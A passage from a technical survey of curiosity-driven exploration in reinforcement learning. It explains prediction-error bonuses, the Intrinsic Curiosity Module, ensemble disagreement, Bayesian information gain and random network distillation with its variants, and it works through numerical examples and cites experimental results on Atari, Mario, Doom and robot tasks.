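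r_int = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

As in Schmidhuber's 1990 scheme, the bonus shrinks as training improves the model. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door, with 1 for open and 0 for shut. If the untrained model predicts 0.2, the bonus for the first pull is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Once the model predicts 0.9, the bonus for the same pull is 0.01.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that the squared error used as this bonus equals −log p(s′ | s, a), up to constants, if the prediction is a bell curve of fixed width. The bonus therefore measures how improbable the next state was given the state and action, not how rarely the agent has tried that action in that state. An agent may earn almost no bonus in a new corridor that behaves like all the old ones, yet keep earning a large bonus at a familiar junction with complicated traffic.

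### Why predicting pixels works badly

If s′ is a picture, every pixel counts equally towards the error. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent looking at leaves in a breeze. The agent can't predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high, even though the leaves don't affect anything it does.

The effect can be large. In a frame of 42 by 42 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, foliage might fill 40 per cent of the frame, with each of those 706 pixels varying at random over the whole range. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for each, which gives an expected squared error of 1/12 per pixel, or about 59 in total on every step. A door of 16 pixels that swings open for the first time adds at most 16, and nothing once the model has learned what the door does.

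### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues therefore make the prediction in a space of learned features. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) has three networks and works as follows:

1. An encoder φ turns each state, made up of the last four screens, into a vector of 288 numbers.
2. An inverse model takes φ(s) and φ(s′), the vectors before and after a step, and predicts which action the agent took. Training on this task shapes the encoder.
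3. A forward model takes φ(s) and the action, and predicts φ(s′).
4. The bonus is half the squared distance between the predicted φ(s′) and the real one, times a scale factor.

The training loss weights the inverse model's error by 0.8 and the forward model's by 0.2. The inverse model is essential because an encoder trained only to make the forward model accurate could output the same vector for every screen, and the forward model's error would then be zero everywhere.

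The inverse model needs information about how the view shifted to infer that the agent turned left, but it doesn't need information about how the leaves moved. Training therefore doesn't push the encoder to represent the leaves, so they should stop contributing to the error.

Training features with an inverse model can also leave out things that matter. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues want the features to include whatever can affect the agent, such as a car driven by someone else. But the car's position rarely helps to identify the agent's last action, so training does little to make the encoder represent it. Burda and colleagues list this as a possible weakness. ICM also fails to filter out randomness that the agent sets off. If one action tosses a coin or changes the channel on a television, the result helps to identify that action, so training encourages the encoder to represent it.

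### Results in Doom and Super Mario Bros.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues tested ICM in a nine-room maze in the game Doom, where the agent received a reward of 1 for finding a vest within 2,100 steps. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, the learning algorithm A3C failed without a bonus but succeeded with either ICM or a version that predicted pixels. From 350 steps away, A3C alone and the pixel version never succeeded, while ICM reached a perfect score in 66 per cent of runs, presumably two of the three that each method had.

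"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" then replaced 40 per cent of every screen with random noise and repeated the 270-step task. ICM still got a perfect score, while the version that predicted pixels did much worse. The noise could drown out the rest of the bonus, but it couldn't attract the agent to any particular place because it was on every screen.

Even with no task reward, the agent got through more than 30 per cent of the first level of Super Mario Bros. It also learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because dying cut it off from new parts of the game. It did not get past a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross.

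The researchers also moved this agent to the third level, where it covered an average distance of 319 without further training. After more training there with curiosity as the only reward, the average fell to 98. They explain that the agent could not get past one difficult point and had already learned to predict everything before it. The bonus was then close to zero, and without a task reward to reinforce good behaviour, the policy slowly degenerated.

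### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments with a forward model's prediction error as their only reward. The environments included 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks and a version of Pong in which the agent played both sides. They used the game score only to evaluate the agents.

They also hid the ends of episodes from the learning algorithm. Otherwise the bonus, which is never negative, would reward the agent just for surviving, as a positive energy offset does. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in play to knock out bricks, staying alive is enough for a high score. With the ends hidden, dying only returns the agent to the start of the game. The agent avoids this because it can already predict what happens there.

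The study compared four sets of features on three properties. Stable features do not change during training, compact ones are few, and sufficient ones keep all the important information.

| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient | Result on Atari games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Yes | No | Yes | Poor throughout |
| Fixed random network | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Beat random play in 70% of games |
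| Variational autoencoder | No | Yes | Yes | No better than the random or inverse-model features, and less steady |
| Inverse model, as in ICM | No | Yes | Maybe | Beat random play in 75% of games |

Inverse-model features beat random ones in only 55 per cent of the Atari games, so ICM's learned encoder added little there. It helped more on new Mario levels. After training on one level, agents with inverse-model features learned faster on two others, while agents with random features learned faster on only one.

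Beating random play is a low standard, and in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than random play. But the Mario agent discovered 11 levels when 2,048 copies of the game ran in parallel instead of 128, and in two-sided Pong the rallies grew so long that they broke the game emulator.

Burda and colleagues suggest that the curiosity reward matches the game score because game designers reward players for finding new things. In Breakout, each brick the ball removes earns points and leaves a less familiar pattern of bricks. If they are right, these results are weak evidence about how curiosity would perform on tasks that nobody designed to be interesting.

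The study also includes a few tests with a task reward. In a nine-room maze with a reward only at the goal, an agent without a bonus never found the goal, while agents with a bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Adding the bonus with an untuned weight of 0.01 raised the score in four of five Atari games with sparse rewards.

### Predicting masked parts of a sequence

A one-step prediction can become easy long before the agent has tried many different sequences of steps. *MIMEx* (Lin and Jabri, 2023) therefore scores short sequences. It encodes the last few observations, hides 70 per cent of them at random, trains a network to fill in the gaps, and uses the error on the hidden parts as the bonus.

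A forward model is a special case in which the hidden part is always the next state. Pseudo-counts correspond roughly to hiding parts of a single state. The designer can keep the bonus from fading too early by hiding more, which makes the prediction harder.

Lin and Jabri built eight robot-arm tasks by taking existing tasks and removing helpful rewards, such as a reward for moving closer to an object. The robot saw only camera images. Over seven runs per task, their method, MIMEx, beat random action noise, ICM and random network distillation on all eight, with the widest margins on the harder tasks of picking up and moving objects. On six standard control tasks, it had the best average on two and did about as well as random action noise on the other four.

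Sequences longer than two steps worked better in the two tasks where the researchers varied the length. Averaging the error over five random masks also helped, since a single mask can be easy or hard by chance. However, the bonus is a prediction error, so it stays high for any hidden observation that no model could predict.

### What prediction error includes

For a model that predicts probabilities, this problem has an exact form. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, consider an ideal predictor that weighs every possible environment by its probability given the evidence. They call −log p the surprisal and prove that

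expected surprisal = information gain + irreducible entropy

Information gain is how much an observation is expected to reduce uncertainty about the environment, and irreducible entropy is the randomness that would remain in any case.

Suppose an agent thinks a lever is equally likely to always open a door or never open it. The first pull has an expected surprisal of 1 bit, all of it information gain, and later pulls have no surprisal. A toss of a coin known to be fair also has a surprisal of 1 bit, but all of it is irreducible, so an agent rewarded for surprisal gets the same reward for every toss. To address this, Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 to reward improvement in the model. Later methods are designed to estimate the information gain itself.

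### Disagreement among several models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train an ensemble of five forward models on the same experience. Each starts from different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the data. The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

r_int = average over i of ‖f_i(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

Here f_i is the i-th model's prediction and f̄ is the average of all five. When the models have had little relevant data, their predictions differ because they still depend on each model's starting weights. With plenty of data, their predictions converge, even if the outcome is random, because each model learns the average outcome.

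Suppose a fair coin gives 0 or 1 and a lever always gives 1. Before training, the five models predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for both, with an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.08. The squared errors in the table below are for the average prediction. The later figures for the coin are approximate expected values when each model learns the average of its own random sample.

| Tries of each action | Coin: squared error | Coin: disagreement | Lever: squared error | Lever: disagreement |
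|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.00002 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that has tossed the coin 10,000 times and never pulled the lever would expect a squared-error bonus of 0.25 from either action, but disagreement is 4,000 times larger for the lever than for the coin.

Another advantage of disagreement is that its formula doesn't contain s′, so the system can calculate the bonus before the agent acts. It can also work out which small change to the action would raise the bonus, instead of learning this by trial and error. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta used this to train a real robot arm, but only over short horizons. On Atari games without a task reward, disagreement usually did about as well as prediction error or slightly better. Those games are nearly deterministic, so there is little randomness for the method to ignore.

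The models can agree and still be wrong. If the agent has tried nine levers that do nothing, all five models may predict that a tenth will do nothing too. The disagreement bonus is then zero, even though pulling the lever could produce a large prediction error. Disagreement can also fade on transitions that are predictable in principle but too complicated for the models, such as how a bunch of keys will fall.

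An ensemble also needs more parameters than a single model. In a comparison in *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ensemble had 26.47 million parameters, while ICM had 4.86 million, including 2.65 million in its forward model.

Yamani, Williams and MacDonald (2026), in *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*, train an ensemble but discard the disagreement between its models. They average the models' predictions and reward the error of that average, along with a measure of how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the image. Averaging makes the prediction error steadier, but for the coin it would still be 0.25. They also use the combined score to choose which past experiences to train on, and report faster learning on simulated control tasks.

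### Information gain and Bayesian surprise

A Bayesian model keeps a probability distribution over its own weights instead of a single value for each. Every observation changes that distribution, and the size of the change is called Bayesian surprise. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, use it as the bonus:

r_int = D_KL[ p(θ | history, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | history) ]

θ is the weights of the forward model, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution is from the old one. The bonus, averaged over the possible next states, equals the information gain. After many tosses of a coin, one more toss barely changes the distribution, so the bonus is close to zero.

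Computing the exact distribution over a large network's weights is infeasible, so VIME approximates it by giving each weight its own bell curve, with a mean and a width, and ignoring any dependence between weights. After each transition, it estimates how far one training step would move these curves, then divides this estimate by a typical value from recent experience.

The tests included three simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, such as a car that earns a reward only for escaping a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached a goal, and VIME did much better. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced VIME's model with one that approximates the distribution over weights more closely and kept the same policy-learning algorithm. Exploration became considerably more efficient on all three tasks in the paper, so the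 quality of the uncertainty estimate matters as well as the formula for the reward.

On the 270-step Doom task, VIME averaged 46 per cent and ICM 100 per cent. This is weak evidence against information gain, because the two agents used different learning algorithms and the screens had no added noise.

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how disagreement and information gain are related. For an ensemble whose members predict probabilities,

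expected information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

If every model gives heads a probability of one half, the average prediction and each separate prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If half the models give a probability of 1 that the lever opens the door and the other half give a probability of 0, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and each separate prediction has an entropy of zero, so the gain is 1 bit.

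They also prove that the information-gain bonus tends to zero as data accumulate, provided that the model's starting assumptions do not rule out the truth and that the truth can be learned from the data. The bonus can shrink slowly. For one class of model and the least smooth dynamics in an example (smoothness 1), their rate implies that halving the bonus takes about 8 times as much data with one input dimension and about 4,000 times as much with ten.

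Caron and colleagues tested the idea on a version of the valley task in which the car's movements were noisier at high speed and near the bottom. As the models learned, the expected information gain fell towards zero, while prediction error and total entropy levelled off well above zero. They then trained agents on routes simulated with the learned models. These agents solved the task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs when the bonus was information gain, and in 8 of 20 when it was entropy.

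An agent that received the same information-gain bonus but learned only from real steps never solved the task in that time. In a separate set of mazes, planning with simulated routes but no bonus helped little. The good results therefore required both the bonus and the planning. ICM and VIME did not plan, so the study's wins over them cannot be credited to the bonus alone.

### Paying once for the same information

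Planning can lead an agent to count the same bonus many times. If it imagines a 15-step route and adds up the disagreement at each step, it can raise the total by staying near one unfamiliar junction, even though a single real visit might resolve the disagreement for all 15 steps.

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, subtract what earlier steps on the route would already have revealed. Their conditional information gain is

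r_t = log(disagreement at step t + noise level − overlap with earlier steps)

The system finds the overlap by comparing how each model deviates from the average at different steps. If the same models deviate in the same directions at two steps, observing one step would settle the disagreement at both. Suppose two steps each have a disagreement of 1 and the noise level is 0.1. The first step's reward is log(1 + 0.1) = log 1.1, or about 0.10. If the second step has the same pattern of disagreement, the overlap is 1/1.1 = 0.91, and subtracting it lowers the reward to log(1.1 − 0.91) = log 0.19, or about −1.66. If the patterns are unrelated, the second step's reward is also 0.10.

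Joseph and colleagues compared CIG with six other bonuses on twelve tasks without task rewards, using the same planning system and five runs each. Plan2Explore, which uses the same ensemble but scores each imagined step separately, came closest to CIG. In a MiniGrid task with a chain of rooms, CIG completed about ten times as many episodes as Plan2Explore. In MiniGrid tasks with a random distractor that responded to the agent's actions, every other method dropped to almost no successes, and CIG still did better than Plan2Explore.

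Other methods beat CIG on some tasks. In one MiniGrid task without the distractor, a method that rewards visiting a wide spread of states had about twice as many successes as CIG. In an easy task with several objects to manipulate, Plan2Explore and random network distillation reached full coverage sooner. Removing CIG's overlap term slowed exploration in a maze with a four-legged robot, which supports the explanation for CIG's advantage. CIG's computation grows with the cube of the route's length, so it may not suit episodes of hundreds of steps.

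### Predictors that learn from their input

Measuring what an agent has learned usually means retraining a model after each observation. Elmoznino and colleagues avoid this by training a sequence model on many environments in advance. The model then takes the agent's history as input and adapts its predictions without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning.

The main reward compares how well the model predicts all later observations with and without the current observation in its input. The reward is higher when the current observation makes the rest of the episode easier to predict. Seeing the result of a random coin toss gives no reward, because it doesn't help the model predict anything else.

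But they also prove that no reward built from a finite number of such predictions can equal the information gain in every Markov decision process. For example, seeing a doorway makes the next view easier to predict, so the agent is rewarded even if it learns nothing new about the building. This error disappears if the result of each action does not depend on the current state, as in a series of separate experiments.

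All three of their tests were of that kind. In the first, the agent chose points at which to measure an unknown function, and some regions gave noisier readings. An agent rewarded for surprisal favoured the noisy regions and collected less useful data than one choosing at random. The second test was the code-breaking game Mastermind, where surprisal worked almost perfectly until the researchers made one colour produce random feedback. It then did worse than random guessing, while the new reward still worked well. The third test, in which the agent had to discover how potions change stones, gave similar results. The agent did not have to travel through familiar states to reach an informative one in any of the three tests, which is the main difficulty in Montezuma's Revenge.

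## How does random network distillation measure novelty?

An agent rewarded for a forward model's errors can get stuck on events that are impossible to predict. Random network distillation (RND) avoids this by training the predictor to match a second neural network's output for each observation, instead of predicting the next state. The second network has random weights that never change. The predictor becomes accurate mainly on observations like those it has trained on, so a large error suggests that an observation is unfamiliar. Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced the method in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) and used it to beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge.

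### The algorithm

The method works as follows:

1. The system creates a target network f with random weights and freezes it. The network turns any observation into a vector of, say, 512 numbers.
2. It creates a predictor network f̂ with its own random starting weights and an output of the same length.
3. When the agent reaches a state s′, both networks process it. The bonus is the squared distance between their outputs:

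r_int = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

4. After each batch of experience, gradient descent adjusts the predictor to reduce this distance on the states in the batch. The policy trains on the same batch, using both the bonus and the task reward.

Training one network to copy another is usually called "distillation". Random network distillation needs no density model or archive of past states, so it adds little computation even when many copies of a game run at once.

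To check that the error tracks familiarity, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on a mixture of handwritten zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images the same. The error on new images of the other digit was smaller when the mixture contained more examples of that digit.

### Why the error falls with familiarity

Suppose, for example, that an observation is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and the frozen target computes 3x₁ − 2x₂. The predictor computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1. The agent visits only the observation (1, 0). Training moves w₁ to 3, but w₂ stays at 1 because it has no effect on the output when x₂ is 0.

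| Observation | Visited | Squared error before training | Squared error after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | No | 9 | 9 |
| (1, 1) | No | 1 | 9 |
| (2, 0) | No | 16 | 0 |

The agent now has a reason to look for observations in which x₂ is not zero. But the error has also fallen to zero at (2, 0), where the agent has never been, because what the predictor learned at (1, 0) happens to give the right output there too. Before training, the errors ranged from 1 to 16, although all four observations were equally new. Both problems also occur in large networks.

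### What a fixed target avoids

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a predictor may have a large error. The only one that indicates novelty is that the predictor was trained on too few similar examples. The other three are that the answer is random, that the network lacks the information or capacity to compute it, and that training failed to find a good solution.

In RND, the target always gives the same output for the same observation, so randomness in the answer cannot cause prediction error. For example, the heads and tails of a coin toss are two observations, each with a fixed target vector, and the bonus fades once the predictor has learned both. The designer can also rule out error from limited capacity by giving the predictor at least the same architecture as the target, so that some setting of its weights would copy the target exactly.

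Poor training can still cause error. A fixed target also doesn't make the observations less varied, so a screen that shows different static every time can stay unfamiliar for a long time.

### Scoring state-action pairs

The original bonus scores only the state that the agent reaches. To score an action as well, the system feeds both networks the pair:

r_int(s, a) = ‖f̂(s, a) − f(s, a)‖²

In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) used this version for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. Such an agent can't test its guesses about unfamiliar actions, so the researchers subtracted the error from the estimated value instead of adding it.

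Nikulin and colleagues found that RND can tell familiar actions from unfamiliar ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks. An earlier study had concluded that it could not, possibly because the predictor in that study's code had two layers fewer than the target. However, joining the state and action into one input still gave poor policies, because the policy could not find the actions with low error. When the state was instead used to rescale and shift values inside the target network, the method performed about as well as methods that use dozens or hundreds of networks. These results don't test the error as a reward for exploring.

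### Normalisation

The target network is frozen, so it can't adapt to the scale of its inputs. If its inputs are nearly identical, its outputs barely differ and carry little information. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract a running mean from each pixel, divide by a running standard deviation, and clip the result to between −5 and 5. They run a random agent before training to get initial estimates of the mean and standard deviation. The policy network receives observations without this normalization.

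The size of the bonus also varies between games and over the course of training. The system divides the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic return, so that the same weight can be used for several games. This does not change the ranking of states, but the same normalised bonus can correspond to a much smaller raw error late in training than at the start.

### Two value estimates

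In Burda and colleagues' main design, the task return stops when the game ends, but the intrinsic return continues into the next game. Suppose an agent can stay where it is and collect 6 units of novelty, or try a jump that kills it half the time. A successful jump leads to 10 units, and after dying the agent restarts near places that still hold 4 units. If the intrinsic return stopped at death, the jump would be worth 5 units on average, so the agent would stay. Counting the novelty available after a restart raises the average to 7, so the agent jumps.

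Treating the task reward this way would cause trouble. The agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. The system therefore trains two value estimates, one for each kind of reward, and adds them:

V = V_ext + V_int

A return is a sum of rewards, so the system can estimate the returns from the task reward and the bonus separately. The two can also have different discount factors. These were usually 0.999 for the task reward, which gives a horizon of roughly 1,000 steps, and 0.99 for the bonus, which gives roughly 100. The task reward had twice the weight of the normalised bonus.

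### Results on six Atari games

Burda and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Most runs used 128 copies of a game and 1.97 billion frames in total. At each step the game repeated the agent's previous action with probability 0.25, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of key presses.

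The forward-model agent in the table below is the same system, except that its predictor receives the current state and action and predicts the target's output for the next state.

| Game | RND | PPO without a bonus | Forward model | Best earlier result | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
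| Pitfall | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,813 | 1,188 |

The bonus made a large difference on Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, and little or none on the other three. On Montezuma's Revenge, the forward-model agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Because the game sometimes repeated an action, the model could not predict whether the next step would cross the boundary, so its error stayed high there. The rest of the system was the same, so this comparison is good evidence for the fixed target. An agent rewarded for an autoencoder's reconstruction error did better than plain PPO but worse than RND.

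Other tests on Montezuma's Revenge varied one design choice at a time:

- With no task reward at all, agents explored more rooms when the intrinsic return continued across games. One run found 21 of the 24 rooms.
- With both rewards, letting the intrinsic return continue still led to more rooms but made little difference to the average score.
- When both returns stopped at the end of the game, two value estimates did slightly worse than one. Their benefit is that they allow the two returns to be treated differently.
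- Raising the task discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score. Raising the intrinsic one to 0.999 as well made it worse.
- More parallel copies helped. An agent with a memory, trained on 1,024 copies, averaged 10,070. In a long run with 32 copies, another such agent visited all 24 rooms and once finished the level.

However, the averages are unreliable. When Burda and colleagues repeated their best setting with ten new runs, the result was very different from that of the original five runs. They suggest that early choices, such as going left or right from the first room, determine much of a run's outcome.

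They also describe a problem that the bonus doesn't solve. The level has six locked doors and four keys, each of which works once. The last room lies behind two doors, so to reach it the agent has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. The novelty of the last room is too distant to make up for the lost reward, and the agent saves the keys only by accident. Once it has collected the rewards it can reach reliably, it often spends its time jumping over a skull or walking between laser gates, perhaps because dangerous moments are rare in its past experience.

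### Where these games stand now

Later systems have passed the average human score on all six games. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues reported in 2019 that Go-Explore, which stores promising states and returns to them before exploring further, averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, which used RND as part of its novelty bonus, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. Researchers now use the hard games mainly to compare bonuses, often with much less training. In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White gave each agent 25 million steps, and none did well on Private Eye.

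RND is still commonly used. Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, used it to train planning agents before giving them a task, and found that it needed less tuning than a newer method, BYOL-Explore. The NovelD bonus rewards increases in the RND error from one state to the next. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies RND to a language model's internal features.

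### What the error measures in theory

For very wide networks, the error can be written as a formula. Suppose the predictor has trained on a single observation x₁ until it fits exactly. Let e₀ be its error before training, and let k(x, x₁) measure how much training on x₁ changes the output at x. Then

error at x = e₀(x) − [k(x, x₁) / k(x₁, x₁)] · e₀(x₁)

At x₁, this error is zero. If x is so different from x₁ that k(x, x₁) = 0, the error is the same as before training.

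An ensemble leads to almost the same expression. Train many networks to output a label y at x₁. A member that starts as the function f₀ ends up with this output at x:

f₀(x) + [k(x, x₁) / k(x₁, x₁)] · (y − f₀(x₁))

The term containing y is the same for every member, so the members differ only in f₀(x) − [k(x, x₁) / k(x₁, x₁)] · f₀(x₁), which has the same form as the RND error. The expected squared RND error is twice the ensemble's variance because e₀ is the difference between two random networks.

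*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a target with K outputs, half of RND's average squared error has the same probability distribution as the variance among K + 1 separately trained networks. This holds for any number of observations. The paper also designs a target for which each output's error is a random draw from the uncertainty of an exact Bayesian model. In a small test with ten training points, the gap between RND and the ensemble shrank as the networks got wider.

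The proof assumes infinitely wide networks with the same architecture, trained to convergence. Under those conditions, the error is zero at every visited observation, whether the agent has been there once or a thousand times. The result therefore explains why RND can detect observations that past data do not cover, but it doesn't show that the error measures how often the agent has visited them. When the bonus for a state declines gradually over many visits, it does so because training is incomplete. Zanger and colleagues leave open how well the equivalence holds for networks of ordinary width, which learn new features as they train.

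### No fixed scale or rate of decay

A count bonus of 0.1 means 100 visits, but an RND error of 0.1 doesn't correspond to a fixed number of visits. Yang, Tao and colleagues show in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) that for a linear network with random weights centred on zero, the expected error before training grows with the squared length of the input. This is why the error at (2, 0) was four times the error at (1, 0) in the worked example. The agent may therefore prefer one new state to another because its pixel values are larger.

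How fast the error decays depends on the optimiser. Suppose each visit triggers one training step that removes a tenth of the gap between predictor and target. The squared error then falls by 19 per cent per visit, and after 100 visits it is less than a billionth of its starting value. If each step removes only a hundredth of the gap, 13 per cent of the error remains after 100 visits. A count bonus falls to 10 per cent of its first value after 100 visits, whatever the learning rate.

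When Burda and colleagues ran more games in parallel, they trained the predictor on a smaller share of the experience, because more data per update would have made the bonus fade faster. They used a quarter of the experience with 128 games and about 3 per cent with 1,024.

### Losing the signal in places never visited

A predictor that copied the target perfectly would give no bonus anywhere. Burda and colleagues take their test with handwritten digits as evidence that ordinary training doesn't generalise that far. But the bonus can disappear in a particular unvisited area long before the predictor matches the target everywhere, as it did at (2, 0).

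In *Self-supervised network distillation*, Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023) took 2,700 screens from a successful game of Montezuma's Revenge, trained the predictor on the earlier ones and measured its error on the later ones. As training went on, the error fell towards zero on the later screens too. The random target's outputs differed clearly between rooms but were similar for screens from the same room, so the predictor had little left to get wrong.

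The predictor's size also matters, though the evidence is mixed. Pecháč and colleagues got their best results when the predictor had more layers than the target. Nikulin and colleagues, who used short lists of measurements as inputs instead of images, found that a larger predictor sometimes matched the target on unfamiliar inputs, and they kept the two networks the same size.

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar fault to the shape of the random function. On a simple curve-fitting task, ordinary random networks were almost straight lines, so data on either side of a gap determined the function inside it, and the uncertainty there vanished. Using a sum of random cosine waves instead kept the uncertainty high between clusters of data, and the wavelength controlled how far each observation's influence reached.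 This relies on the distance between inputs reflecting their similarity, which it often doesn't for images.

In the same study, RND reached more states on the deep-sea grid and a simulated cheetah than an agent that explored only through random actions, but it failed in a spiral maze. The new method reached more states than RND in the maze and on the cheetah. It also changed how the agent estimates future novelty and periodically reset parts of its networks, and the resets made the biggest difference in the maze.

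### Bonuses that come too late

The agent receives the original RND bonus only after it reaches a state, so the value network's estimate for an untried action can be arbitrary. Strehl and Littman's algorithm instead gives untried actions the highest value. Wahab and colleagues tested the effect of this difference on a deep-sea grid with 1,275 reachable states and no task reward. Over 10,000 episodes, the RND agent quickly found about 300 states and then almost stopped finding new ones.

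Their own method found all of them. It keeps an ensemble of networks that learn to predict random value functions, and adds the largest error for each action to that action's estimated value, so the agent can prefer an action before trying it. In a simpler version, the networks learned to copy random functions of the state and action, much like RND applied to state-action pairs. This version covered more of the grid than RND but not all of it, probably because its errors shrank before the agent had explored what each action led to. The advantage was much less clear on Atari games, where RND did about as well on Breakout, Pong and Qbert and slightly better on Pitfall, with three runs per agent.

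### Training the target

Pecháč and colleagues try to keep the novelty signal from fading by training the target as well as the predictor. The target learns, without labels or rewards, to give clearly different outputs for different screens. They tried three training methods. The most consistent, SND-VIC, brings the outputs for consecutive screens closer together while making each number in the output vary across screens and keeping it uncorrelated with the other numbers.

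Each agent was trained about nine times on six Atari games and four games from Procgen, whose levels are computer-generated. The agent received a reward of 1 whenever its score rose. SND-VIC earned more than RND on nine of the ten games, although the difference on Venture could easily be due to chance. On Montezuma's Revenge, SND-VIC averaged 8.45 rewards per episode and RND 5.33. On the Procgen game Jumper, they averaged 9.76 and 0.03. On Solaris, RND earned 3.84, less than an agent with no bonus (8.08), while SND-VIC earned 10.85. Every method earned zero on Pitfall, where moving creatures kept the predictor's error high in rooms the agent had already visited.

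Whenever the target changes, the predictor has to relearn familiar screens, so part of its error no longer measures novelty.

### Learning from many targets

Another way to repair RND is to design the error so that the algorithm can estimate the number of visits from it. Suppose two frozen targets output 0 and 2 for some observation, so their mean is 1 and their variance is 1. On each visit, the predictor trains on one of the two outputs, chosen at random. If it learns the exact average of the values it has trained on, its prediction differs from the true mean by 1 after one visit, and the expected squared gap after n visits is 1/n. The algorithm can compute the true mean from the targets, so it can estimate n from the gap.

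Yang and colleagues use this idea in distributional RND, which has N target networks. Its bonus combines the squared gap with an estimate of 1/√n. In a small test, its starting bonuses were more even than RND's, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution of 0.007, compared with 0.038 for RND. After training, its bonuses' divergence from 1/√n was about half that of RND's.

The count estimate can be very noisy. It divides (f̂² − mean²) by the variance, which in the example gives either −1 or 3 after the first visit. These average to the correct value of 1, but −1 has no real square root. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses (f̂ − mean)² instead, which gives 1 in both cases. The method, RDD, also draws each training value from a bell curve around a frozen network's output, as if there were infinitely many targets. If the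 curve's width shrinks to zero, RDD becomes ordinary RND.

Both derivations assume that the predictor stores an exact average. A constant learning rate breaks this assumption, and the bonus stops fading, as it does with pseudo-counts. If each visit moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the newest value, the squared gap settles at about 5 per cent of the variance, the level an exact average would reach after 19 visits. To account for this, Fang and colleagues include a second term in their bound on the bonus, based on the distance between the trained predictor and the ideal one.

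In a comparison with eleven other methods on twelve tasks, RDD came first or tied for first on every task except Gravitar, where it scored 3,342 and distributional RND scored 3,875. On Montezuma's Revenge, RDD scored 8,239, distributional RND 6,829 and RND 5,494. But RND averaged 8,152 in its original experiments, so much of RDD's lead there may come from a weak baseline. The reported standard error for every other method on that game is also exactly zero, which is implausible for separate training runs. RDD's lead over RND was proportionally larger on several robot tasks. It scored 13,221 against 6,522 when a simulated hand used a hammer, and 192 against 0 when an arm had to push an object to a target.

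## Should novelty be judged against all past experience or the current episode?

Random network distillation and the count bonus both compare an observation with everything the agent has seen since training began. Such bonuses are called global, or "lifelong" in some papers. An episodic bonus compares the observation only with earlier ones from the current episode, and its memory resets when the next episode begins.

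### Why a global bonus can fade too early

Suppose an agent has walked a long hall so often that the RND bonus there is close to zero, but it has always turned back before the door to the room at the end. The agent receives the bonus only when it reaches a state, so it no longer has a reason to go further.

*Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this a fundamental limitation of bonuses that vanish. *ELEMENT* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows it in a maze of 20 by 20 squares, where every episode began in the top left corner and lasted 700 steps. By the 50th episode, a global bonus gave large rewards deep in the maze. By the 300th, the rewards along the routes to those parts had fallen, the rewards near the start had risen, and the agent often got stuck in dead ends nearby.

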